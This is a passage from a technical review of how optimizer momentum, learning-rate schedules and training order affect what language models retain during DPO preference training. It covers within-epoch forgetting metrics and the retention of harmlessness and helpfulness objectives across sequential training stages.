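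This remedy makes the absolute difference in weight tiny, but only by postponing almost all of the learning. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the matched buffer averages over about 380 steps. Within a 16-step window, the first gradient gets a weight of about 0.04 and the last about 0.003, so the first still counts about sixteen times as much as the last. If training stopped there, roughly 380 updates' worth of gradient would remain in the buffer.

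### What is left of the effect in a long run

The same formula covers a whole run if $K$ is the total number of updates. In a run as long as Olmo's DPO stage, with 2,031 updates and $\beta=0.9$, only the last 21 gradients have a weight below 0.9, and only the last six fall below one half. Swapping batches 500 and 501 changes their weights by practically nothing, because whatever the buffer holds back at one step it releases over the next few dozen. The remainder at the end is

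$$\beta+\beta^2+\beta^3+\dots=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}=9$$

updates' worth of gradient. That is less than half a percent of the run, and Olmo's learning rate has almost reached zero by then.

Sweeney's memory coefficient has the same ceiling. For two equal blocks, it is 29 in a 16-step window, 84 in a 64-step window and 90 in a 256-step window, in units of a tenth of a gradient. The largest curvature coefficient rises from 11.5 to about 15,000 over the same range and overtakes the memory coefficient between 24 and 32 steps. The actual crossover also depends on the learning rate and the local curvature, but in any long run the curvature term can grow much more.

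Sweeney also estimates how the effects of many windows add up. If each window is shuffled independently, the effects partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of the number of windows. The total can grow in proportion to the number of windows if they all have the same bias, as in a sorted curriculum. The estimate includes a factor for how much of each window's displacement remains at the end of the run. For momentum alone, this factor should be small except for windows near the end, because the next window applies what is left in the buffer.

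AdamW's average of squared gradients may have a more lasting effect. AdamW takes a smaller step on a batch that follows several batches with large gradients, and later steps do not make up the difference. The effect seems minor within short windows. In 192 measurements on models of up to 14 billion parameters, holding the average fixed changed Sweeney's first-order prediction by a median of 4.4%.

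Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) studied much longer training in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They trained language models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters from scratch, then measured each finished model's loss on its training batches, in order. A low loss means the model has retained the batch well. Large changes to AdamW's two decay factors hardly altered the shape of the curve of these losses, even when they switched momentum off by setting the first factor to zero. The learning-rate schedule and the weight decay did alter it. So momentum's positional weights probably explain little of what a model retains from a long run.

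An example's position matters more in short fine-tuning runs. A single pass over 5,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 takes 39 updates, and the last 21 again have weights below 0.9. If the learning rate is still high when such a run stops, a pair's place in the shuffle affects how much of its gradient reaches the model. The same is true of a checkpoint that a researcher saves and tests partway through a longer run.

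### Resetting the buffers

A more direct remedy is to clear the momentum buffer whenever the data changes. In the window with eight steps on each kind of data, clearing it after step 8 gives both blocks a total weight of 2.87, whichever comes first. This removes the first-order gap, but it also discards the part of the first block's gradient that was still in the buffer, about 64% of the total. With AdamW, also restarting the step counter would avoid most of this loss, because the correction for an empty buffer scales up the early steps. But the average of squared gradients would then have to start again from very few batches.

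Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, tested resets on image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network for a few momentum steps on the same images, altered differently for each copy (for instance, by blurring or colour changes). They then trained both copies on the same second batch to see whether it would bring the copies' predictions on 2,000 held-out images closer together or further apart.

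| Effect of the second batch, over 50 set-ups | Momentum kept | Momentum reset |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions moved further apart | 35 | 22 |
| Predictions moved closer together | 12 | 25 |
| No significant change | 3 | 3 |

After the reset, the effect remained significantly positive in 22 of the 50 set-ups and reversed direction in 14, so Sevetlidis and Pavlidis overstate the change when they describe the effect as collapsing. Runs without momentum behaved like runs with a reset, which also suggests that the momentum buffer is the cause.

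They also compared training on A then B with the reverse. After a reset, the difference between the two orders typically grew more slowly with the number of steps, but it did not disappear. This is expected if the reset removes the buffer's contribution but leaves the curvature term. The experiments used at most six steps per batch and no language models, so they don't show how a reset would affect a model's refusals.

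### How a falling learning rate changes the weights

The learning rate has a simpler and, in long runs, much larger effect on an example's weight. It multiplies each batch's contribution. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it an implicit importance weight in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*.

Olmo's recipe makes these weights very uneven. If the learning rate decays to zero, the last tenth of the updates receives only 1.1% of the learning rate summed over all steps, while the second tenth, just after warmup, receives 18.9%. Each of these stretches contains about 26,000 preference pairs.

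Late pairs also face less overwriting, and the earlier one-weight example shows how the two effects can offset each other. At a constant learning rate, its forty steps, all of A and then all of B, ended at −0.77. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.1 to almost zero over the forty steps, the weight ends at +0.05. The steps on B are now too small to undo what the model learned from A, and the example that came first has a slight advantage. (The balance is this close only because of the numbers in the example. With weaker curvature there would be less forgetting to offset, and the small steps would leave the late example at a clear disadvantage.)

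Luo and colleagues found the same interaction in pretraining at a realistic scale. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text than shuffling. This advantage shrank until it was negligible as they decayed the learning rate over a longer period or to a lower final value.

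Two methods recovered the benefit of sorting the data. One lowers the learning rate only to about a third of its peak. The other keeps the rate constant and averages the weights of the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise much as decay does but without shrinking the late steps. With sorted data, averaging scored 50.95 on a set of eight benchmarks, against 50.56 for the best shuffled run with ordinary decay. Averaging with shuffled data scored only 49.94, so the gain came from combining averaging with sorting.

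Changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which order is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, a 2026 paper with more than 250 runs, studies when to introduce a fixed amount of mathematical text into training on general web text. When the learning rate fell throughout training, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked best. At a constant rate, saving all of the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematics. The best results came from a compromise that kept the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowered it only in the last 10–40% of the remaining time. This held in all 19 sweeps over the length of the decay, on a 630-million-parameter model and on a larger one that uses only some of its weights for each token.

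The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. Its developers raised the share of curated data in the last tenth of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed at its peak until then, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule, which reduces the rate gradually from early on. They suspect that under the cosine schedule the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

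The optimizer's weighting by position may explain a result from Llama 3. Meta trained its models on extra mathematics problems at the very end, which worked well for the 8-billion-parameter model but did not improve the 405-billion-parameter model's results on the corresponding test. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the large model's final phase lasted only about three updates, while the learning rate fell from an already tiny $8\times10^{-7}$ to zero. With $\beta=0.9$, momentum would have cut the weight of those three gradients further, to 0.27, 0.19 and 0.10. They did not retrain the model to confirm this explanation.

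In pretraining, weight decay also reduces the influence of early batches, because every step slightly shrinks the weights, including what earlier updates contributed. This hardly matters in preference training because the learning rates are so small. With Olmo's schedule and a weight decay of 0.1, the total shrinkage would be about 0.01%. A pair's nominal weight in preference training is essentially the learning rate at its step. A developer who saves safety pairs for the end of the run in the hope that the model will retain them better should therefore also delay the learning-rate decay. The evidence for this advice comes from next-token training on web text, code and mathematics, and the effect on refusals could be different.

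## What it means to forget an example before the epoch ends

Within-epoch forgetting happens when a model improves on an example by training on it, then loses that improvement before the epoch ends. To find out whether a model keeps late safety pairs better than early ones, a developer has to measure how much of each pair's effect remains. A final refusal rate can't show this because it combines the effects of thousands of pairs. Three scores for each preference pair are enough to measure the forgetting.

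### The retained share

Let $m_0$ be a pair's preference margin relative to the reference model just before the update that includes the pair. Let $m_1$ be the margin just after that update and $m_2$ the margin at the end of the epoch. The retained share is

$$R=\frac{m_2-m_0}{m_1-m_0}.$$

Suppose the margin is 0.20 before the update, 0.50 after it and 0.32 at the end. The model gained 0.30 and still has 0.12 of that, so $R=0.4$. The reference model's part of the margin is the same at all three moments and cancels out, so margins measured without a reference give the same share. (Dividing each response's log-probability by its length, as the Olmo team does, can change the share, because the chosen and rejected responses usually differ in length.)

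This is only a working definition, and $R$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

| $m_0$ | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $R$ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.4 | The model lost 60% of the gain |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.33 | Later batches strengthened the preference |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.33 | The pair ended up worse than before its update |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 12 | The first gain was too small for the ratio to mean much |

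Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) encountered the problem in the last row in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars, and tracked the log-probability of key phrases. From these they computed nearly the same ratio, which they call retainability. Passages that the model had barely learned could give very large values, so they removed outliers. Another solution is to divide the total retained gain of many pairs by their total initial gain.

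"Just after" also needs a definition. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which fits many pretraining experiments into a single run, reports that the loss on an inserted batch reached its lowest point about 25 updates after the model trained on it. Momentum is a likely reason for the delay, since at the usual setting only a tenth of a gradient takes effect at the first step. In the example above, measuring $m_1$ after a single step might give 0.23 instead of 0.50, which would make the retained share 4. Chang and colleagues took the highest value within 50 updates. That allows for momentum, but noise biases a maximum upward, which makes later forgetting look slightly larger than it is. Measuring at a fixed delay of 25 updates avoids this bias.

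The delay matters little in a run of 2,031 updates like Olmo's, but in a run of 39, the epoch would end before anyone could measure $m_1$ for nearly two thirds of the pairs. The model also has more time to forget early pairs than late ones, so a share of 0.4 is hard to interpret unless the researcher also gives the number of updates between $m_1$ and $m_2$.

### Subtracting general drift

Interference from other pairs can change a pair's margin even if the model never trains on it. To find out what a particular pair contributed, a researcher therefore needs control pairs that the run leaves out. If their average margins at the same three moments are $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$, the corrected share is

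$$R_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(m_2-m_0)-(c_2-c_0)}{(m_1-m_0)-(c_1-c_0)}.$$

Suppose the control pairs stay at 0.20 during the first interval and then rise to 0.26. That rise of 0.06 is general drift and accounts for half of the 0.12 that the trained pair seemed to retain, so the corrected share is 0.2. If the control pairs had fallen to 0.14 instead, the corrected share would be 0.6.

A model's loss on a passage can fall because it remembers the passage or because it has improved at predicting text in general. To separate the two in pretraining, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, took saved checkpoints of a 100-million-parameter model trained without repeating any data and compared the loss on text it had already seen with the loss on unseen text. The advantage of seen text had mostly disappeared after another one to five billion tokens of training. The forgetting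 curves for checkpoints between 20 and 500 billion tokens overlapped, so this model forgot at much the same rate early and late in training, at least with the constant learning rate they used.

The corrected share measures different things depending on the control pairs. If they teach the same rule as the trained pair, it measures only what the model retains about that one pair. Control pairs on unrelated subjects remove only the drift that affects everything. The most exact control is a second set of runs without the pair. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes definitions of memorisation based on this comparison, which take the expected performance on an example of models trained with it and subtract that of models trained without it. Doing this for thousands of pairs would take far too many runs.

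### When losing one pair matters

A model might learn from 1,000 preference pairs to refuse questions about lethal doses of medicines, and from one further pair to answer a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. Forgetting the details of one of the 1,000 pairs, such as its exact wording, does no harm, because the model can still learn the rule from the other 999. But it can't relearn the exception from any other pair, so if it forgets the exception, it will refuse to answer the parent.

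Interference makes the difference larger, because the 1,000 pairs tend to strengthen one another but probably push the exception towards refusal. The average retained share would barely reflect this loss. If the 1,000 pairs each retained 0.9 and the exception retained −0.2, the average over all 1,001 would be 0.899.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that remembering one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. They compared nearly 30 models before and after various kinds of further training, recording the result for each question in 12 public benchmarks. A question that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly afterwards counts as forgetting, and the reverse counts as a gain. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, it might have forgotten 10%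 of the questions and gained none, or forgotten 15% and gained 5%.

Some of these changes are only luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still guess it. On questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that change from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy. The fraction estimates how many questions the model first got right by guessing, and the second factor is the probability of getting such a question wrong later. With four options and the accuracies above, the result is 2%, so forgetting of 15% becomes 13%. (Their own worked example subtracts about four percentage points at these accuracies, which doesn't match the formula.) The estimate assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after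 are independent.

After this correction, most of the training methods Harmon and colleagues examined caused low to moderate forgetting. Ordinary instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on knowledge and culture questions, while performance on mathematics improved. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. Some code-trained models put their answers inside program code or gave a number where the test expected an option letter. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

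The same weights give the same preference margin, apart from rounding. But if a researcher records only whether the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, pairs with margins near zero will switch back and forth after tiny changes, which is one reason to record the margin itself. Chance does affect the result when a test samples an answer, as many refusal tests do. A model that refuses a request half the time can appear to forget or learn between two identical tests.

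### Forgetting events across epochs

The retained share differs from an older measure of forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) defined a forgetting event as a change from classifying a training example correctly to classifying it incorrectly. Checking every example after every update would have taken too much computation, so they checked each example only when it came up again in training. In a single-epoch run, no example comes up again, so this method finds no forgetting events, however much the model forgets.

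On handwritten digits, 92% of the training images never had a forgetting event in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figure was 31%. The images that networks forgot most often tended to be unusual. When Toneva and colleagues gave a fifth of the photographs random labels, the networks forgot those photographs most, and each had at least one forgetting event. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most forgettable examples also tended to be atypical of their class. Exceptions to a safety rule are atypical, and so are pairs whose chosen and rejected responses someone swapped by mistake. A low retained share can therefore mean that the model lost something valuable or that it resisted a bad label, and someone has to read the pair to find out which.

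Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance on earlier data after training moves to a different task or dataset. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, distinguish it from forgetting in ordinary training because the data in ordinary training remain available. A single-epoch DPO run falls between the two cases. The mix of data stays the same, so the model keeps seeing similar pairs, but it sees each particular pair only once. Toneva and colleagues showed that forgetting can happen without a change of task. They split 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs at random into two halves and trained a network on each in turn for 20 epochs. Performance on one half fell somewhat while the network trained on the other.

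Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, studied forgetting in fine-tuning with two pretrained image classifiers, a set of retinal scans and a set of bird photographs. At the end of every epoch, they checked whether each training image was classified correctly. Between 55% and 77% of the images stayed correct once the classifier had learned them. Among the rest, an image that was correct at one check had a 2–5% chance of being incorrect at the next, and an incorrect one had a 47–70% chance of recovering. Less than 1% of images showed the steady decline of psychology's classic forgetting curve.

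The researchers repeated the training with ten seeds, which changed the initial weights, the random alterations to the images and the batch order. The rankings of images by how quickly they were forgotten correlated at 0.37 to 0.59 between runs. How quickly an image is forgotten therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the run, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of batch order because the other two factors changed with it. Their earlier analysis found almost no correlation because it matched images by their row in the dataset, and the rows held different images in different runs. Anyone comparing preference pairs across shuffles could make the same mistake.

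Daga and Ramu also tested whether showing fragile images more often would help. Every sampling method drew the same number of images per epoch, so none could gain an advantage from longer training. Their sampler for fragile images was almost uniform at its first setting, so it tested very little. They strengthened it until the most favoured image was 28 times as likely to be drawn as the least favoured, but accuracy still didn't improve. None of 48 comparisons with uniform sampling was significant after correction for multiple testing, although with three seeds per method they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more. They attribute the result to the classifier usually relearning a forgotten image within an epoch or two without extra exposure. A single-epoch preference run shows each pair only once, so the result does not show that extra exposure would be useless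 there.

### A loss that falls before the example returns

Checks at the end of each epoch miss whatever happens in between. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten gradient steps on each, and measured the loss on all 100 after finishing each one. The loss on an article dropped sharply when the model trained on it, then rose gradually as the model trained on the others. This is forgetting within an epoch of fine-tuning, but the task was next-token prediction, and each article got much more concentrated training than a preference pair gets in a batch of 128.

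When Yang and colleagues repeated the articles in the same order, the loss on the first article rose during the second epoch until the model reached about the sixtieth, then unexpectedly began to fall. Before the model trained on the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had lost. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. It was stronger in larger models and hardly appeared in the smallest, which had 160 million parameters. No context contained more than one article, so the model could not have learned the order by reading them together. The evidence suggests that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so training on one also helps with those close to it in the cycle.

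Reshuffling the data each epoch eliminated the recovery, and the loss on the article kept rising until the model saw it again. Most preference runs shuffle, so they should not show the effect, and neither should single-epoch runs, because no order repeats. When an order does repeat, measuring the share of preferences retained at the end of the epoch could miss much greater forgetting halfway through.

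### Suppressed or erased

A low retained share shows that the model's behaviour has changed back. The model may still contain most of what it learned and be able to recover it quickly, or it may have lost it altogether. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using an artificial language whose grammar they had written. They trained small models on the full grammar, then on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the missing rules. But they still interpreted those rules correctly when they appeared earlier in the text, and this ability declined only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

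The two losses also scaled differently with the learning rate $\eta$. The behaviour disappeared after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, as expected if every update pushed in the same direction. The internal representation decayed after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, which fits random noise that slowly adds up. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour would last ten times as long and the representation a hundred times as long. Preference training uses very small learning rates, so if this scaling carries over, one epoch is much more likely to suppress an established ability than to erase it.

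A test with real languages gave a similar result. A model pretrained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. If French training resumed before they deteriorated, the model recovered French immediately, but afterwards it relearned the language much less well. A comparable test for preferences would retrain a model on a pair it seems to have lost and check whether the margin rises faster than on a similar pair it has never seen. A safety study would also check whether a model that no longer refuses a request still represents it as harmful. A preference learned from one update may leave much less to recover than French, which the model learned over a whole pretraining run.

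A model can retain traces of training order even when they have no obvious effect on its behaviour. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, for five epochs each. The datasets contained the same kinds of questions about different famous people, with each name replaced by a random string so that the model could not use prior knowledge. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations. When tested on people left out of their training, the probes distinguished those in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

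The model then trained for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, which did not reward telling them apart. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above chance. When the data had been mixed from the start, the probes did no better than chance, so the signal comes from the order of training. The signal also appeared when each dataset got only one epoch, with more varied examples to keep the amount of training the same. Training again on an earlier dataset moved the people in it to the "most recent" end of the scale, but recency alone cannot explain why the signal survived the mixed training.

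This is good evidence that blocked training leaves a mark in a model's activations that later shuffled training doesn't completely remove. It isn't evidence of lost preferences, because the experiment contained no preference pairs, and a probe can detect when the model learned about a person even if the model answers questions equally well about people it learned about early and late. The experiment's six long blocks also separate the data far more strongly than an ordinary shuffle does.

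### The missing measurement in preference training

Pretraining research provides strong evidence that models forget individual examples within a single pass. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found it harder to tell from a finished model whether it had trained on an example if the model had not seen that example recently. Bergsma and colleagues found that a finished model performs about as well on its earliest training batches as on unseen text. Chang and colleagues found that a model's gain on an invented fact faded quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law. Repeating the same passage gave a larger gain than paraphrasing it, but the model also lost that gain faster. Training with larger batches slowed forgetting.

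Nobody appears to have published the corresponding measurement for preference training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) comes closest. It follows groups of training pairs through DPO on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. DPO rarely changed which response a model ranked higher, and mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. In one group, though, correct rankings became incorrect. The paper plots these groups over the whole run, so it doesn't show how much a pair gained from its own update and how much of that gain it later lost. Bhandari and colleagues compare individual pairs, but only before and after a complete second stage of training. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), understanding DPO requires tracking how the influence of updates accumulates within and across epochs.

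The measurement would take little extra compute in each run. The training program already computes $m_0$ for the DPO update. Getting $m_1$ and $m_2$ means scoring the pair twice more, and a sample of a few thousand pairs would be enough. As controls, a researcher could score 200 held-out pairs every 25 updates. In a run like Olmo's, this would add about 16,000 scorings, compared with the 260,000 pairs that the model trains on. Most of the compute would go to repeating the run with different shuffle seeds, so that the same pair occupies several positions. Without those repeats, a researcher could not tell whether a low share was due to the pair itself or to its place in the order.

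## Which preferences survive a later stage of training

Developers often train a model on one set of preferences and then another, such as harmlessness and then helpfulness. Adding a stage takes less compute than retraining on everything, but it can weaken what the earlier stage taught. This loss is easier to measure than forgetting within an epoch, because a researcher can save the model after each stage and test every copy on the same held-out pairs.

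### Four pairs of objectives in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, using one epoch of DPO for each objective. Four public datasets supplied two objectives each. HH-RLHF has separate collections of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, which share fewer than 1% of their prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal. HelpSteer2 supplied verbosity and coherence, and UltraFeedback supplied instruction-following and honesty. Each stage lasted 58 to 875 updates.

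To keep results comparable, Bhandari and colleagues always evaluated against the original Llama model, even though the training reference changed between stages. They report the average preference margin relative to that model, multiplied by $\beta=0.3$. They also report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs whose margin is higher than the original model's. An accuracy of 50% is therefore neutral, and 60% means that the margin is higher on 60% of pairs, not that the model prefers the chosen response 60% of the time.

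The table follows the objective that came first, before and after the second stage.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin of the first objective | Accuracy on the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
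| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instructions | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, later helpfulness training reduced the harmlessness margin by 23.6%, and later harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. Both preferences stayed above neutral. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness preference was strong and grew further during helpfulness training. On UltraFeedback, training on each objective improved the other. Instruction-following training alone brought honesty to 84.3%, slightly above the 82.4% reached by honesty training alone.

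On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness doubled during harmlessness training, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points. This can happen when some pairs gain a lot and many others lose a little. The retained share defined earlier would be about 2 for these averages, so using it alone would miss the drop in accuracy.

### Forgetting without much of an order effect

In the two HH-RLHF runs, forgetting lowered accuracy by as much as 10.7 points, but the final models differed by at most 2.4 points. Harmlessness accuracy ended at 61.4% when harmlessness came first and 59.7% when it came last. Helpfulness accuracy ended at 55.4% when helpfulness came first and 57.8% when it came last. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the differences between the orders may be noise.

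Harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin by about the same amount whether or not helpfulness training came first. It lowered the margin from zero to −0.508 in the original model, and from 0.731 to 0.228, a drop of 0.503, in a model already trained for helpfulness. So most of what looks like forgetting also happens in a model with no earlier helpfulness training.

If the effects of the two stages simply added up, their order would make no difference, however much each stage damaged the other. The sums below use the first-stage results to check how close the runs came to this. Each sum adds an objective's gain when the model trains on it alone to the change in that same objective when the model trains only on the other one.

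| Objective | Sum of separate effects | Final margin if trained first | Final margin if trained last |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
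| UltraFeedback instructions | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

Every final margin is within 27% of the sum. In six of the eight rows, the objective finished with a higher margin when it came last. The other two rows are both for harmlessness, which finished higher when it came first. The accuracies split the same way, and the largest accuracy gap between orders is 3.8 points, for verbosity.

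Bhandari and colleagues report only one seed, 42, and no repeated runs, so nobody knows how much these gaps would change in a rerun. Another shuffle might have reversed several of the comparisons between orders. The large losses on HH-RLHF are less likely to be due to chance, though each also comes from a single run.

### Which pairs gained and which lost

Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual held-out pairs. They calculated each pair's margin without a reference model, dividing each response's log-probability by its length. They sorted the pairs by their margin after the first stage, split them into four equal groups and measured how much each group's margin changed during the second stage. In the table, a positive number means that the margin on the first objective grew.

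| First objective, then second | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | Pairs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

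In the worst case, training on helpfulness and then harmlessness with HH-RLHF, the margin still rose for almost four in ten preference pairs, and in the best case it fell for more than a fifth. The largest changes were usually in the quarter of pairs with the highest margins after the first stage, but these margins fell in one dataset and rose in another. A preference that the model holds firmly after the first stage can therefore still weaken in later training.

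Sorting pairs by their first-stage margin can by itself produce some of the HH-RLHF pattern. The highest quarter includes pairs whose margins happened to rise unusually far in that stage, and those margins tend to shrink whatever training follows. This can't explain the UltraFeedback result, where the highest quarter's lead grew.

Dividing the margin by length can also change whether a preference appears to survive. When coherence training followed verbosity training on HelpSteer2, the average verbosity margin fell by 6.7%, but the length-adjusted margin rose in 60.9% of the pairs. Dividing by length probably explains the difference, since the reference model cancels out here too. The chosen response in a verbosity pair is usually the longer one, and a small change per token adds up over a long answer. Anyone who reports that a preference survived should say which margin they used.

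### Do opposed gradients cause the loss?

Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the old and new objectives were almost perpendicular during the second stage. They were testing a natural explanation for forgetting, that the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. If they did, a step on the new objective would raise the loss on the old one, by the interference formula. At five to eight points in each run, they compared the gradient of the current batch with the gradient of the earlier objective on one fixed batch, using only the adapter's weights. The average cosine in each of the eight runs was between −0.007 and +0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition.

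They find little evidence of direct opposition and suggest other causes, such as indirect drift in the model's representations or the absence of the old data. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only LoRA weights and a fixed batch.

The measurements rule out strong opposition between single batches. Some training methods remove the part of each gradient that conflicts with an earlier objective. At a cosine of −0.007, that part is only 0.005% of the gradient's squared length, so such methods would remove almost nothing from any one batch's gradient.

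Near-zero cosines don't rule out opposition between the objectives as a whole. The objectives in UltraFeedback clearly help each other. Honesty training raised the instruction-following margin from 8.195 to 15.114, but the average cosine during that stage was only +0.004. In the opposite order, the help was just as clear and the cosine was −0.001. The cosine could therefore also stay near zero when objectives conflict strongly.

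Noise in the batches may be the reason. Suppose each batch gradient is the sum of a signal, common to all batches of that objective, and noise peculiar to the batch. If the signal accounts for a share $\rho$ of the squared length in both gradients, then roughly

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)\approx\rho\,\cos(s_A,s_B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two signals. With $\rho=0.02$, a measured cosine of −0.007 would correspond to −0.35 between the signals, which is considerable opposition. The noise tends to cancel over hundreds of updates while the signal accumulates. Two batches of the same objective would have an expected cosine of about $\rho$, so measuring that would show how to read the small numbers, but Bhandari and colleagues don't report it. (If the run used AdamW, the library's default, the actual steps also pointed in a different direction from the gradients.)

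Their second test compared the adapter's weights after the first stage with the change in those weights during the second. These directions were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.004. But the weights include the random starting values of LoRA's matrix $A$, which alone would have a length of about 48.9 under the library's default settings. The lengths measured after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4, so the test mostly compared the second stage's change with random numbers. On HH-RLHF, the second stage moved the adapter by about 9% of its length. Even if that had completely reversed a first-stage change of the same size, the cosine would have been only about −0.09. Subtracting the starting values first would make the test much more sensitive.

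The margins suggest that the two objectives conflict on HH-RLHF, since training on either one alone lowered the other's margin below its value in the original model. It is still unclear how much of this comes from first-order interference and how much from curvature.

### Giving each objective its own directions

If objectives interfere because they change the same parts of the weights, a developer could try to keep their updates apart. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, built a method on this idea. After the first stage, say on harmlessness, they decompose the adapter's weight change into separate directions and rank these by strength. The strongest ones carry most of what the stage taught. The next stage may change the weights only along directions outside that group:

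$$\Delta W_{\text{new}}=\hat U\hat U^{\top}\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}},$$

where the columns of $\hat U$ are the permitted directions, and the product $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ deletes everything else from the gradient. A search decides how many directions to permit. It tests how much strengthening them would reduce the average reward on harmlessness examples, and by default at least two thirds of that reward must remain.

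The supporting theory assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions. The new stage then has no first-order effect on safety, and only curvature can lower the score. The paper's bound on the curvature effect limits how far the score can rise. This is presumably a sign error, since the bound is meant to limit how far the score falls.

Lin and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3 model in both orders on 10,000 harmlessness pairs from SafeRLHF and 10,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback, with three epochs on each set. The harmless rate is the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that a safety classifier accepts. A language model judges the helpfulness win rate. The starting model had a harmless rate of 46.73% and a helpfulness win rate of 50%.

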